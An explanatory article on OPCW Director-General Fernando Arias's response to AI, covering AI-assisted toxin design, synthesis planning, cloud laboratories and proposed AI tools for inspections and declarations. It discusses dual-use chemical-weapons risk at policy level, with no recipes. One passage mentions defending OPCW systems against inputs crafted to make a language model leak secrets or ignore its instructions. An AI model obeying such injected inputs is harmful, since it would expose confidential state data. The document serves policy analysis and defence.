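# Fernando Arias on AI and Chemical Weapons

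## Who is Fernando Arias, and how did AI reach his agenda?

Fernando Arias is a Spanish diplomat who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) from 25 July 2018 to 24 July 2026. The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 under which 193 states have renounced chemical weapons. In his second term, Arias turned the organisation's attention to artificial intelligence (AI). He warned that it could help people design new poisons, but he also wanted his inspectors to use it. He faced the question of whether the Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, could cope with AI.

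Arias made his career in the Spanish foreign service. He was Spain's ambassador to the United Nations in 2012 and 2013 and a vice-president of the General Assembly's 68th session, according to Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Fernando Arias Assumes Office as OPCW Director-General* (2018). From 2014 to 2018 he was both ambassador to the Netherlands and Spain's permanent representative to the OPCW, so he first knew the organisation as a representative of one of the states that govern it.

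Those states chose him as Director-General in late 2017, and he took over from Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey in July 2018, becoming the fourth person to hold the office. *OPCW Names New Director-General* (Kimball, 2026) dates his service from 2017, when he had been chosen but had not yet started. Under the rules in the OPCW's *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025), a Director-General may serve two four-year terms, and Arias served both. The same decision appointed the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior Matter to the post from 25 July 2026.

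### What the Convention bans, and what inspectors check

The members of the Convention, called States Parties, may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. Chemical weapons are hard to define because many toxic chemicals are dual use, meaning that industry needs them but an attacker could use them too. The Convention therefore uses a general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical that someone intends for a prohibited purpose is a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Arias restated this rule in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022), explaining that it matters because some dangerous chemicals are on no list. If an AI program proposes a poison that no chemist has seen before, and someone makes it to hurt people, the ban already covers it.

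The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, and each state must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities to the OPCW. The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, then sends inspectors to check whether these declarations are true. In *Reflections on Eight Years of Collaborative Work*, a June 2026 farewell interview in Diplomat Magazine, Arias said that nearly 5,000 industrial and research facilities were under monitoring.

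Inspectors reach only a small part of these in a year. In July 2024 Arias reported 82 industry inspections since March, against a full-year target of 200 (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 106th Session*, 2024). Thirty of the 82 concerned scheduled chemicals. The other 52 went beyond the schedules, to plants classed as "other chemical production facilities". But routine inspections go to plants that a state has declared, and the declarations have gaps. For 2022 the Secretariat found 618 mismatches between exporting and importing states' reports of scheduled chemical transfers. These involved 94 States Parties, and Arias complained that few of them ever told the Secretariat how they had resolved the mismatches.

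The lists also change slowly. States Parties added chemicals to the schedules for the first time in November 2019, more than twenty years after the Convention took effect.

For 26 years the OPCW's biggest task was to oversee the destruction of old chemical arsenals. That ended in July 2023, when the United States eliminated the last of the world's declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023), given that October to the smaller governing body of elected member states, Arias counted this among the main goals of the Convention. He recalled in the 2026 interview that some of the OPCW's founders had expected the organisation to shrink to a very small staff at this point, or to close. Arias's article *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (2024) argues that it is still needed.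 The new priority was to prevent the re-emergence of chemical weapons.

The OPCW's scientific advisers had raised AI years before the last chemical weapons stockpile was destroyed in July 2023. Arias's busiest months on AI came after that, but the dates don't really support the suspicion that the organisation took up AI because it was short of a mission.

### What a Director-General can do

A Director-General has a staff and can call meetings, ask scientists for advice, put proposals to the States Parties and speak in public, but the states make the decisions.

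Arias could not change the Convention or its schedules. In 2026 he said he expected the schedules to need more technical amendments, but his office allowed him to do little more than say so. He also could not regulate the companies that build AI systems. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group that Arias set up, states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. On this subject, the report proposes only that the organisation join the international discussion and contribute to standards, such as those for certification.

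He also could not open a case without being asked. In May 2024, with Russia and Ukraine accusing each other of using toxic chemicals, the Secretariat announced that its information was insufficient to support any conclusion, and that it could look into alleged use only after at least one State Party had made a specific, substantiated request. The same would presumably apply if someone were suspected of using a weapon they had designed with the help of AI. Funding also limited what he could do. Arias reminded the Executive Council in July 2024 that only the States Parties could give the Secretariat the people and funds it needed, and the later working group on AI depended on financial support from the European Union and the United States.

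Arias had no power to impose rules on AI developers, so it would be unfair to fault him for not doing so. He can fairly be judged on whether he asked the right questions early enough and whether he described the danger accurately.

### How AI arrived

The OPCW's scientific advisers brought AI to its attention before Arias took office. Article VIII of the Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. *Scientific Advisory Board Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference* (Forman, 2018) quotes a passage describing their job, which is to give the Director-General specialised advice that he can pass on to the states. About every five years, the Board surveys science for a Review Conference, where the States Parties take stock of the treaty. The Board issued one such survey, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*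 (2018), on 30 April 2018, twelve weeks before Arias took office. It included a section on big data, informatics and AI, and the Board recommended that the OPCW keep assessing them.

The Board's monitoring of AI is more safely dated from 2018, although the Secretariat has since said in the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) that it goes back "more than a decade". The evidence for the earlier years is thin. For 2012, the working group's report could cite only a remark by the Board about growing databases of chemicals and the global sharing of data, and for 2017, only a workshop in Brazil where AI was one of several subjects.

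The Board's interest then became more specific. The agenda for one of its sessions included an item on AI in the chemical sciences, with talks on using computers to plan how to make a chemical and to estimate its properties (OPCW, 2021). On 16 and 17 June 2022, the Board and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, the world body for the discipline, jointly held a workshop on "Artificial Intelligence Assisted Chemistry" at OPCW headquarters (Boyd and Forman, 2023). It covered drug discovery, laboratory automation and synthesis planning.

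Arias was slower to take up AI, at least in writing. In September 2022 he replied to the report of the Board's full session, held in the days just before the workshop. His 21-paragraph reply covers detectors, pesticides, the schedules and a software tool for customs officers, but does not mention AI.

The tone was different five months later, in February 2023, when Arias answered the Board's next five-yearly survey in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023). He called the development and spread of AI "particularly striking" and named it, with 3D printing and biotechnology, among the advances that mattered most for the Convention. The response discussed the benefits at some length before the dangers. He then asked the Board to watch AI "with renewed interest" and to look for specific ways the Secretariat could use it. The response already outlined most of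 what he later said about AI.

The States Parties had both documents before them at the Review Conference in May 2023. The conference ended without an agreed final document, according to CBW Events' conference reports, so the states gave Arias no joint instruction on AI there. In 2024 he acted under his own powers to convene meetings and commission work.

On 22 and 23 April 2024 he brought ten outside experts to The Hague, two of them members of the Board, to meet a small group of his directors and specialists. They met at headquarters and at the ChemTech Centre, the laboratory and training site the OPCW had opened the year before. IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture took part alongside academics, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risk. The purpose was to learn what AI could already do and where it was heading.

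Arias reported the result to the Executive Council in July. The experts had agreed that AI "can already generate formulas for new dangerous toxic chemicals", and had broadly agreed that producing a chemical from such a formula was still very difficult. They also thought the field was moving fast enough that the OPCW should keep watching it, stay in touch with the States Parties and take part in the relevant international forums. The first two points became the core of Arias's public position, and he was still making both in June 2026. They deserve some caution as evidence, because they are the informed opinions of ten people who talked for two days and tested nothing, and the account of their agreement is Arias's own summary.

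On 23 May, the Secretariat sent all States Parties a note about the meeting. Four days later the Board opened its regular session, where Arias briefed the members on what he had heard. By the end of the week they had recommended a temporary working group on AI, in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), and had advised him to prepare the group's questions carefully, ideally through a dedicated workshop.

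On 28 June Arias gave the keynote address at a Berlin conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction, at the invitation of the German Federal Foreign Office. Up to 160 people attended, according to Germany (2024). He spoke there of a "high risk", according to *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024). Plans for a larger conference in Rabat that October were already under way. On 9 July, eleven weeks after the April meeting, he told the Executive Council that he had decided to set up the working group, and credited the Board with recommending it.

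It is hard to say whether Arias or the Board led on AI. The Board took up the subject first and made the formal proposal. But it did so days after Arias had briefed it on an event of his own, and a Director-General with no interest in AI could have failed to act on the recommendation. Germany praised his "early and proactive engagement". "Early" is fair if he is compared with other diplomats, but his own advisers had already been working on the subject for six years.

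### The AI working group

The Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (the AI working group) had a mandate from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members represented 14 States Parties. Eight worked at universities. Others came from the Austrian armed forces, the Korea Military Academy and a Chinese research academy for information technology, and four came from Google DeepMind, Accenture, the synthesis-software firm Chemical.AI and the chemical-information service CAS. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture, a member of the Board, chaired the group, with the Moroccan professor Hajar Mousannif as her deputy. Two of the three companies from the April 2024 meeting had people in the group, and a researcher from the third, IBM, spoke at its first session. The members therefore had close knowledge of the tools, but some of them earned their living from the technology they were assessing.

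The terms of reference named six technical areas:

- predicting how to make a given chemical;
- automated and remote production;
- the care and reliability of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the spectra by which analysts identify them;
- combining data from several sensors;
- simulation and training.

For each area, the members had to say what had newly become possible, what obstacles remained, and which non-technical factors might speed or slow adoption. Further questions about the OPCW itself covered the warning signs of misuse, the AI tools mature enough for the organisation to adopt, the likely effect on verification, and the existing safeguards that might help prevent abuse.

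One of the four subgroups covered synthesis and automation, another data, a third prediction and sensors, and the last simulation and training. The whole group then had to reach consensus on every finding and recommendation. It held three full meetings, in The Hague from 9 to 11 April (OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025)), in Shanghai from 24 to 26 June (OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025)), and at the ChemTech Centre from 16 to 18 September (OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025)). It also met online every two weeks from March to November. The members heard 26 presentations, ten from fellow members, 13 from invited experts and three from Secretariat staff, who explained what verification and inspection work requires. They also used AI in their drafting, chiefly the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which helped them keep track of successive versions.

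This was a much more thorough exercise than the two days of April 2024, but it produced the same kind of evidence. The terms of reference called for a review of current capabilities and expected near-term progress, not experiments, and 15 people working by consensus tend to settle on cautious wording. The review also describes AI as it stood in 2025, and the field changes a lot in a year. Key members met in December to draft the text, and the report came out in March 2026, when Arias had about four months left in office.

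## How did Arias think AI makes chemical weapons easier to obtain?

Developing a new chemical weapon requires finding the formula for a poisonous chemical and then making the chemical. Arias thought AI had already made the formula easier to get, but that making the chemical was still hard. He set this out most fully in Brussels on 12 November 2024, at a conference of the European Union's consortium on disarmament and non-proliferation. In *Keynote Speech by the Director-General of the OPCW*, Arias (2024) said AI could help create formulas for extremely dangerous new chemicals. He said producing them took money, special equipment and significant expertise, which made it "an extremely difficult task" for non-state actors such as terrorist groups.

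He did not expect this to last. He said AI was developing so fast that "soon, and we don't know exactly when, but soon", AI-powered production would be within reach of more people.

The obstacles he named hold back a small group far more than a government with a chemical industry. In the same speech, Arias recalled that OPCW investigators had identified the Syrian armed forces as the user of chemical weapons in five cases and the terrorist group ISIL in one. A state with laboratories and chemists might be able to use a new formula today, but a terrorist group probably could not. Such a group also has little need for a new formula, since the older chemical weapons are well known and its difficulty is in making them.

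In October 2024, Hong Li, an OPCW official, said chatbots such as ChatGPT may make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for making chemical weapons, C4ISRNET reported. This risk applies to known weapons as much as new ones. Arias (2025) made a similar point about the internet in a June article, *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. He wrote that the internet, including the dark web, had opened up access to equipment, substances, instruction manuals and expert advice. His warnings about AI, however, mostly concerned new formulas.

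### From November 2024 to June 2026

In Brussels, Arias had said that the new algorithms and language models needed "certain professional expertise" alongside them. Nineteen months later, in his farewell interview with Diplomat Magazine, he was more confident that AI made toxic chemicals easier to design. He said that formulas for new and extremely toxic chemicals could now be obtained "quickly, easily and cheaply", without extensive manual research or laboratory capacity, and he no longer mentioned the need for expertise.

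His view of production had changed less. He said the step from formula to chemical "remains complicated", "for the time being". One adjective in a magazine interview is weak evidence of a shift, though "complicated" is milder than "extremely difficult". By his own account, the change he had expected "soon" had not yet happened. He did not repeat the forecast, and said only that such technologies might make it easier for people with bad intentions to create and use new poisons. The forecast has not failed, however, because he had never given a date or said how many more people he had in mind.

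Arias's statements did not harden steadily over time. In an April 2024 article, he wrote that new and more toxic chemicals "can be produced faster, cheaper, and more covertly", without warning that production was the hard part. He had added that warning by July, after meeting the ten AI experts, but he left it out of his June 2025 article, where he wrote that automation had boosted chemical production capacity and made illicit production much harder to detect. In both articles he was arguing that the world still needed the OPCW. The Brussels speech and the 2026 interview are better statements of his view because in them he said which part was easy and which was not.

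Arias made his broadest remarks in Berlin on 28 June 2024. "Very few things are very clear", he said, but AI clearly represented a "high risk", and "we will not be able to neutralise completely the risks" it poses. According to Stickings, he also called it perhaps the most worrying of the new technologies and said that it added precision and lethality to existing weapons. He was speaking about weapons of mass destruction in general, at a time of open wars, and gave no probability, so his judgement that the risk is high is hard to test. His claim that the risks can't be completely neutralised is easier to accept, because the programs that help chemists find medicines can also help someone look for poisons, and nobody is going to withdraw them from the drug industry.

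The AI working group used calmer language than Arias. One key takeaway in the OPCW (2026) slides presenting its report was "Significant opportunity, with managed risk". The difference is partly due to their roles. The group's members said they had assessed AI from a purely scientific and technical perspective, and left political considerations to the Director-General and the States Parties.

### Laboratories that are easier to hide

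New formulas were only one of eight effects that Arias listed in Brussels. Most of the others have to do with hiding the work or delivering the result:

- AI would help automate laboratory equipment, and would power cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet.
- AI-powered 3D printers would produce laboratory equipment.
- Nanotechnology would shrink laboratories, so that a site put to malicious use would be harder to detect.
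- Drones with AI would deliver toxic chemicals more efficiently, and AI would make the weaponisation and autonomous deployment of chemicals easier and cheaper.
- Disinformation would grow, and would confuse people about sensitive parts of the OPCW's work.

Arias explained some of his reasoning in the Diplomat Magazine interview. Governments watch for weapons programmes partly by controlling international trade in equipment. Someone who prints the equipment locally doesn't need to import it, so those controls don't apply. Automation also lets a laboratory run with very few staff, which leaves fewer people who might reveal the programme.

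These arguments are plausible, but they describe a different danger from the one in his two-step argument. Fewer staff and a smaller building are useful to an organisation, probably a state or a well-funded group, that can already produce a chemical weapon and wants to keep it secret. They are much less useful to someone who cannot produce one. Disinformation does not help anyone obtain a weapon, though it could make it harder to establish who used one.

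It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI, since drones, 3D printers and small laboratories all exist without it. In the 2025 article, Arias wrote that AI had increased the efficiency and power of the other technologies "exponentially", but he gave no figure. He also wrote that quantum computing had become "instrumental" in designing new chemicals, but gave no example. The six technical areas he set for the AI working group did not include 3D printing, drones as weapons or disinformation, so the group's findings are mainly a test of his claims about design and automated laboratories.

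On 10 March 2026, Arias told the Executive Council that the Secretariat remained alert to the misuse of AI and drones. He also pointed the States Parties to the working group's report, which was already on the OPCW website although the Scientific Advisory Board had not yet formally adopted it.

### What the working group found about design

The group largely agreed with Arias about design. In the OPCW report, the members found that AI is already helping people find new molecules and predict their properties, including toxicity, more quickly. Drug companies want such predictions to discard harmful compounds early, but a malicious user could look for the harmful ones instead. The members thought publicly available prediction tools might let people with limited formal training in chemistry screen large numbers of molecules without a laboratory. This is close to Arias's "quickly, easily and cheaply",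 though the members wrote mostly about what "may" or "could" happen, while Arias spoke as if it were already routine.

The best-known demonstration dates from 2022, when Fabio Urbina and three colleagues redirected a commercial drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it suggested 40,000 candidates in six hours. They made none of them. The program only predicts that a molecule is toxic. The molecule may be unstable or impractical to make, and to use it as a weapon someone would still have to produce enough of it and deliver it. The predictions also depend on the quality of the data behind them. According to the OPCW summary of the group's September 2025 meeting, Carolina Horta Andrade, a Brazilian specialist in computer-aided drug discovery, told the group that better data matter more than a more complex algorithm.

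### What it found about production

Arias says little about how someone who has a chemical's formula would work out how to make it. Chemists do this by reasoning backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ingredients, and AI programs can now propose such plans.

The working group explained that people who wanted to make highly toxic chemicals used to need a great deal of tacit knowledge, meaning the skill in troubleshooting, adjusting and scaling up that chemists acquire through practice. They also needed ingredients, equipment and suppliers. The group found that AI planning tools make planning faster and less technically difficult. Arias treated "significant expertise" as a single obstacle, but it includes both knowing what to do and having the practical skill to do it. AI is reducing the need for that knowledge, but it has done less to replace practical skill, and an AI-generated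 plan does not supply ingredients or equipment.

The group heard about one laboratory test of this. Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology had written a master's thesis with the Austrian armed forces on whether non-state actors could produce chemical weapons with AI and a low-tech laboratory. She used six planning programs to find ways to make two precursors, which are ingredients of chemical weapons. The programs produced 34 routes in total. She judged them on feasibility, safety, cost and required skill, then tried four in the laboratory.

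Some reactions gave the right product, and others failed because she could not reproduce them, the technical standards were low, or the AI's suggestion was wrong. Many of the proposed routes involved hazardous chemicals, but several seemed to need only basic laboratory skills, which she regarded as a security concern. She concluded that problems of purity, reproducibility and technical requirements limit the tools, but that the tools are improving and becoming easier to get, which lowers the barriers to misuse.

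Four routes are a very small sample. Steinöcker was a trained chemist and had chosen molecules that were fairly easy to make, so a novice attempting an actual weapon would presumably do worse. The programs dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Still, the results are more direct evidence than the ten experts' opinions from 2024, and they fit Arias's statement that production "remains complicated" quite well.

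### Automated and remote laboratories

If AI-powered production becomes available to more people, it will most likely be through automated laboratories. The working group distinguished cloud laboratories from self-driving ones, in which AI also decides which experiment to run next. The group cited a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations already running cloud laboratories. A customer can design an experiment from anywhere in the world, and the provider's machines handle all the materials.

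Luke Rogers of On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American firm that makes medicines close to where patients need them, told the group about an automated system that guides users, including non-experts, step by step through making or formulating a drug. In a six-month pilot project, the firm supplied about 12,000 doses of seven drugs. The members saw that such guidance could be dual use. They noted that it makes synthesis more approachable, but that the initial design and formulation still require expertise.

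At the same meeting, the subgroup on synthesis and automation agreed that automated and self-driving laboratories were advancing rapidly but were still used mainly for research and development. Because of cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up, making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human work and expertise, "thereby limiting the immediate risk of misuse", according to the OPCW summary. The members added that continued vigilance was important. Arias agreed that production was hard, but he never explicitly said that this limited the immediate risk, and he spoke more about what was coming.

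The final report gives somewhat more support to his view of the future. The members wrote that automated laboratories were becoming more modular, more commercial and easier to operate remotely, and that this suggested they would be used more widely. They also wrote that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, can now coordinate the design, evaluation and improvement of a chemical process. These are good reasons to expect the barrier to fall, but they don't establish that it will fall "soon". The OPCW report gives no date, and cites a review that found the long-term course of self-driving laboratories hard to predict because cost, intellectual property and safety concerns all affect it.

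Cloud laboratories also offer only a partial way to escape notice. Customers don't have to buy ingredients or equipment, so authorities that monitor those purchases may miss some of the activity. But the provider receives the order, does the work and can keep a record of both. Whether customers escape notice therefore depends largely on whether providers check who they are and what they ask for.

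The group found that some AI planning services do not rigorously check who is using them. It considered having vendors verify users' identity and purpose, screen requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The members also expected some accidental misuse by people who did not know the rules or trusted the software too much, whereas Arias spoke almost entirely about malicious actors.

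### Evidence borrowed from biology

Some of the group's more worrying statements rest on research about biology. The group cites an article on AI and synthetic biology as one source for the idea that AI and automation "deskill" complex work, so that people with less training can do it. The proposal to test models before release comes from a study of biological AI models, and the group's members said only that a similar approach "may be relevant" to chemistry.

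Many biological agents can multiply by themselves, so a small amount may be enough to start an outbreak. An attacker using a chemical has to make the full amount, and the group counted skill in scaling up among the things that have historically held people back. Evidence that AI helps a novice with a task in biology is therefore a poor guide to whether the same novice could produce a chemical weapon. Steinöcker's four routes are evidence about chemistry, though they are a narrow basis for a judgement.

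## How did Arias want inspectors to use AI, and what was done?

Arias warned about AI but also wanted the OPCW to use it. He said it could help with laboratory analysis, inspections, investigations, forensics, sampling and training, and he was interested in drones that carry sensors. By the time he left, the OPCW had paid for research and had a detailed plan, but there is little sign that inspectors were using AI routinely.

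Arias gave his clearest account of progress on 24 November 2025, in a speech to the annual conference of all States Parties. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) says the Secretariat "continues to explore" virtual reality, 3D printing and AI in its processes and training. That could mean anything from reading about a tool to testing it. His example was a virtual reality demonstration at the ChemTech Centre that July, which may not have involved AI.

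He was just as tentative about drones. He said they had "the potential" to help inspectors detect chemicals in real time, take samples, combine readings from several sensors and monitor sites remotely. He did not say that inspectors were already using them for this.

Arias did not mention AI when he described finished work. In Ukraine, OPCW teams had used "the latest technological tools" to confirm that the chain of custody for samples from the battlefield was intact. Two laboratories then independently found the same riot control agent in the samples. Results from an AI tool for investigations would have to withstand scrutiny as well as matching findings from two independent laboratories.

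The OPCW could try new equipment at the ChemTech Centre, which Arias said had put the organisation in a strong position to keep pace with technology. He described the centre as a place for training and demonstrations. In the year before his speech, it hosted 840 of the 2,881 training days that the Secretariat delivered, coordinated or joined. He did not mention any AI system running there.

### The AI Research Challenge

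The OPCW invested in new AI tools mainly through its AI Research Challenge, which it launched in mid-2024 with money from the European Union and the United Kingdom. It chose four projects in 2025. One of them compares mass spectrometry data, which record the masses of a chemical's fragments, to see whether samples match. A match may help investigators connect a chemical used in an attack with one found somewhere else.

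In the March 2026 OPCW report, the AI working group wrote that the challenge "will provide a wealth of information" on predicting compounds, their properties and their spectra, and on using AI in chemical forensics. The group called this a first step towards learning how accurate and useful computer-generated data are. It had no results to report, so the challenge is evidence that the OPCW was willing to fund research, but not yet that the methods work.

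The most useful result from the sample-matching project would come from testing the software on samples whose origins the researchers know but withhold from it. The rate of false matches would matter most, since a false match could lead investigators to blame the wrong state.

### A system for processing declarations

The working group's most detailed proposal concerns paperwork. About 90 states submit declarations, in any of six languages. Nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages. A declaration can be half a page long or more than 2,000 pages. Staff must type in the non-standard data, which is slow and leads to mistakes. Many older records exist only on paper or as poor scans. The Secretariat therefore has information going back to 1997 that it cannot easily search or compare.

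The group proposed a system that would work in four steps:

1. Software converts each declaration into machine-readable text and translates it into English, while keeping the original unchanged. People fluent in both languages check the translation, which is difficult because the same chemical can have several names.
2. The software picks out the relevant data and arranges them in a standard form, so that staff can compare them with the state's earlier declarations.
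3. An expert checks each record against the original, corrects anything the software got wrong, and approves the record only when it is accurate.
4. The system stores approved records in a secure database that staff can search by meaning as well as by exact words. It logs when each declaration arrived, who checked and approved the data, and who has looked at them since.

The software must not correct what a state wrote, even if it looks like a typing error. A declaration is a formal submission by a government, and the Secretariat may need to ask about an apparent mistake.

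In an invented example, Northland declares that it exported 40 tonnes of a scheduled chemical to Southland in 2025. Southland sends a handwritten form, which the software reads as an import of 4 tonnes. The software flags the 36-tonne difference, and an inspector opens the scan of the form. The form does say 4 tonnes, so the record stays as it is.

The software can find the difference in seconds, but it can't tell whether a shipment arrived late or went missing, so the inspector then writes to both governments. The governments explain that one shipment of 36 tonnes left Northland in December and arrived in January, so Southland will include it in its next declaration. The inspector checks the shipping papers, records the explanation and makes a note to look for the 36 tonnes next year. If the figure on the form had been 40, the inspector would have corrected the software's reading, and the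 log would record the mistake as the software's.

The group gave mismatches between imports and exports as an example of what the system could help find. But the Secretariat already finds many of these, and Arias complained that few states explained how they had resolved them. Faster software would not make governments reply, though it could give staff more time to follow up with them.

How much time the system would save is also unclear. An expert would still have to check every record, and checking a 2,000-page declaration properly takes a while. The group cited a reduction of about 75% in the time needed to prepare data for AI, but that figure is for financial services and comes from a company that sells data software. A trial on real declarations would be much better evidence.

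The group proposed starting with a pilot, using a limited number of declarations under close supervision. It wanted the OPCW to test the software on documents for which staff already knew the right answers, and to set error rates that would trigger a wider review. The group warned that similar systems elsewhere had needed a large initial investment in training data, testing and staff.

Much of the design follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations and has similar problems with formats and languages. The IAEA is a sensible model because it also has to protect governments' secrets and keep their trust. According to the group, however, it had only begun to develop its own AI tools for processing reports.

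### Confidentiality and responsibility

Declarations contain confidential information about industry, so the OPCW cannot paste them into a commercial chatbot. It keeps sensitive data on computers with no connection to outside networks, and the group said any AI system must work on those computers. The group also wanted strict limits on who could see the data, and protection against inputs designed to make a language model reveal secrets or ignore its instructions.

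The Secretariat would have to tell States Parties how it was using AI and what safeguards it had. Qualified staff would make every decision about what a declaration meant for verification. The group considered the proposed systems "high-risk" by the standards of laws such as the European Union's AI Act, because a mistake could seriously harm security and trust.

Keeping a person in charge is the right principle, but that person may still miss mistakes. Someone who has approved hundreds of correct records may stop looking closely. The group recognised this danger and wanted staff to learn what errors AI typically makes and to keep a "healthy scepticism" about its results. It also wanted the OPCW to redesign the work around these checks instead of adding software to existing procedures.

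### Identifying unknown chemicals

AI could also help analyze samples. Laboratories often identify a chemical from its spectrum, a characteristic pattern of measurements. Software compares this pattern with those in a library of known chemicals, but may not identify the chemical if it is missing from the library.

AI offers two ways around this. A model can predict a chemical's spectrum from its structure, so analysts can add unmeasured chemicals to the library. It can also suggest structures that might have produced a measured spectrum. The group thought both methods could help when investigators face a new chemical or a sample that mixes several substances with contamination from the surroundings.

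It described predictions of chemical properties as particularly useful for the nerve agents that States Parties had recently added to the schedules, because little public information exists about them. These predictions could help the Secretariat choose detectors and protective equipment. But the shortage of data also makes them hard to check. A model that does very well on common chemicals may still be wrong about an unusual one.

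The group also recommended that the Secretariat explore using AI to study chemicals related to known chemical weapons, so that it could prepare for these chemicals before anyone used them. This would use the design tools that worried Arias for defense. The results would need careful protection because they could also interest an attacker.

Combining several sensors could reduce false alarms, because sensors that measure different properties of a substance are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. Some of the group's examples come from other fields, such as lung cancer detection and a fire alarm that could distinguish smoke from e-cigarette vapour. EU-SENSE, a European Union project closer to the OPCW's needs, combined fixed and mobile sensors to estimate the level of a chemical threat.

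The group was enthusiastic about the accuracy of these methods, but it wanted models built for the task, because general-purpose models perform badly with the noise of a particular instrument or with overlapping signals. It also wanted the OPCW to test the models against reference standards with its designated laboratories, the outside laboratories that analyse its samples. The results would have to be good enough to defend in a legal dispute.

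### Inspection planning, training and a secure assistant

The group's advice on open-source (publicly available) information was more modest. AI could search satellite images and other public material to help staff judge the terrain around a site and how to reach it, and could draft a risk assessment before a mission. These uses mainly serve planning and the safety of inspectors, who would still have to check the results.

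The group recommended training with simulations that use virtual reality or add computer images to a real scene. Trainees could practise inspecting an abandoned plant or a dangerous store of old weapons, and repeat the exercise as often as they needed. AI could change the scenario during the exercise and give feedback afterwards.

The University of Vienna and the non-profit Fondazione SAFE have developed AI characters for this kind of training. The characters react to a trainee's tone and wording, and may give wrong answers if the questioning is aggressive. Practising with them could teach inspectors things about interviewing frightened witnesses that a written script would not.

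The headset simulations do not reproduce the heat and weight of protective clothing, and a trainee who knows there is no danger will feel less stress. Some people get motion sickness, and others may treat the exercise as a game or become overconfident. The group wanted trainees to wear real protective clothing and use real detectors during the simulations. It also said inspectors must continue to train with real chemical warfare agents under controlled conditions.

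The simulations could record trainees' heart rates, stress levels and decisions, so the OPCW would have to protect those data too. The group added that staff who could not physically tolerate the equipment should not have their careers harmed as a result.

The group's other main proposal for internal use was a secure assistant, similar to a chatbot. It would translate and summarise documents, draft reports and emails, and help inspectors find technical information about equipment or industrial processes. Staff would have to check its answers before using them. The IAEA already has an assistant like this that runs on its own computers without an internet connection, so there is more practical experience with this idea than with the declarations system.

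### Who would do the work?

These systems need people who can build and maintain them. The group said the Secretariat should seek to hire AI specialists, including data scientists and software engineers. It also saw a need for data engineers. It proposed advanced training for about five to ten of the OPCW's existing experts and basic training for everyone.

Arias had asked for much less. The draft budget for 2026 and 2027 included one new post that combined AI and data science with knowledge management, the work of recording and passing on what staff know. These subjects overlap, because the group also wanted the OPCW to document how its AI systems worked in case their builders left. But one person could not do the jobs of several specialists and handle knowledge management too. That person could perhaps run a small pilot, choose suppliers and advise colleagues.

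The States Parties adopted the budget on 25 November 2025, the day after Arias's speech. The published decision (OPCW, 2025) does not name the AI post, but it authorises the posts listed in an appendix to the draft budget, so the states very probably approved the AI post. There is no clear public record of anyone filling it.

Arias had little room to ask for more. The OPCW's budget, about €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027, had to cover everything from industry inspections to staff costs. The organisation also needed substantial voluntary contributions for its work in Syria. By October 2025, late payments by member states had forced the Secretariat to use up its entire cash reserve, which could pay for only about five weeks of work even when full.

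The states settled the budget about four months before the working group's report came out, so they could not have considered its final recommendations. But they planned to reassess the organisation's finances during 2026 and adjust the 2027 budget if necessary, which gave Arias's successor a chance to ask for more money.

In March 2026, Arias offered the report to the states as "a basis for further discussion". It still needed both his endorsement and the Board's adoption, according to the OPCW text of his speech. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public record that either step followed before he left in July, or that the Secretariat has started the declarations pilot. The Secretariat may have begun some of this work without announcing it.

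## Did Arias think the chemical weapons treaty can cope with AI?

Arias thought the Convention could cope with AI if governments changed how they applied it. He did not call for a new treaty, and he saw little chance of rewriting the existing one. He recognised that the Convention bans many more chemicals than inspectors check. He asked governments to deal with this gap but left the solution to them.

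In his Berlin keynote on 28 June 2024, Arias said the situation was "quite different" from the one in which states had designed the Convention, and that its implementation "must be adapted" to "spectacular" scientific and technological developments. Thomas Schieb, Germany's ambassador to the OPCW, quoted these remarks that October in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Thomas Schieb* (2024). Onzila Aziz, a researcher at a Pakistani institute, uses nearly the same quotation in Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, but gives the Berlin conference a name that closely matches that of the Rabat conference held four months later. Schieb's version is more reliable because Germany hosted the Berlin event.

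In June 2026 Arias told Diplomat Magazine that the Convention was still "resilient and technically sound", but that its text "is showing its age" and that political tensions made substantive amendments "extremely difficult". He was asking for changes in implementation, which covers what states declare, what inspectors check and what tools they use. Much of this can change without amending the treaty's text. He expected governments to need more technical changes like the one they made after an attacker used a novichok nerve agent in 2018, when they added related chemicals to the treaty's schedules.

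The Convention's rules help explain why he had more hope for technical changes. Under Article XV, a single vote against an amendment defeats it. The schedules are easier to change, because a change recommended by the Executive Council passes unless a state objects within 90 days.

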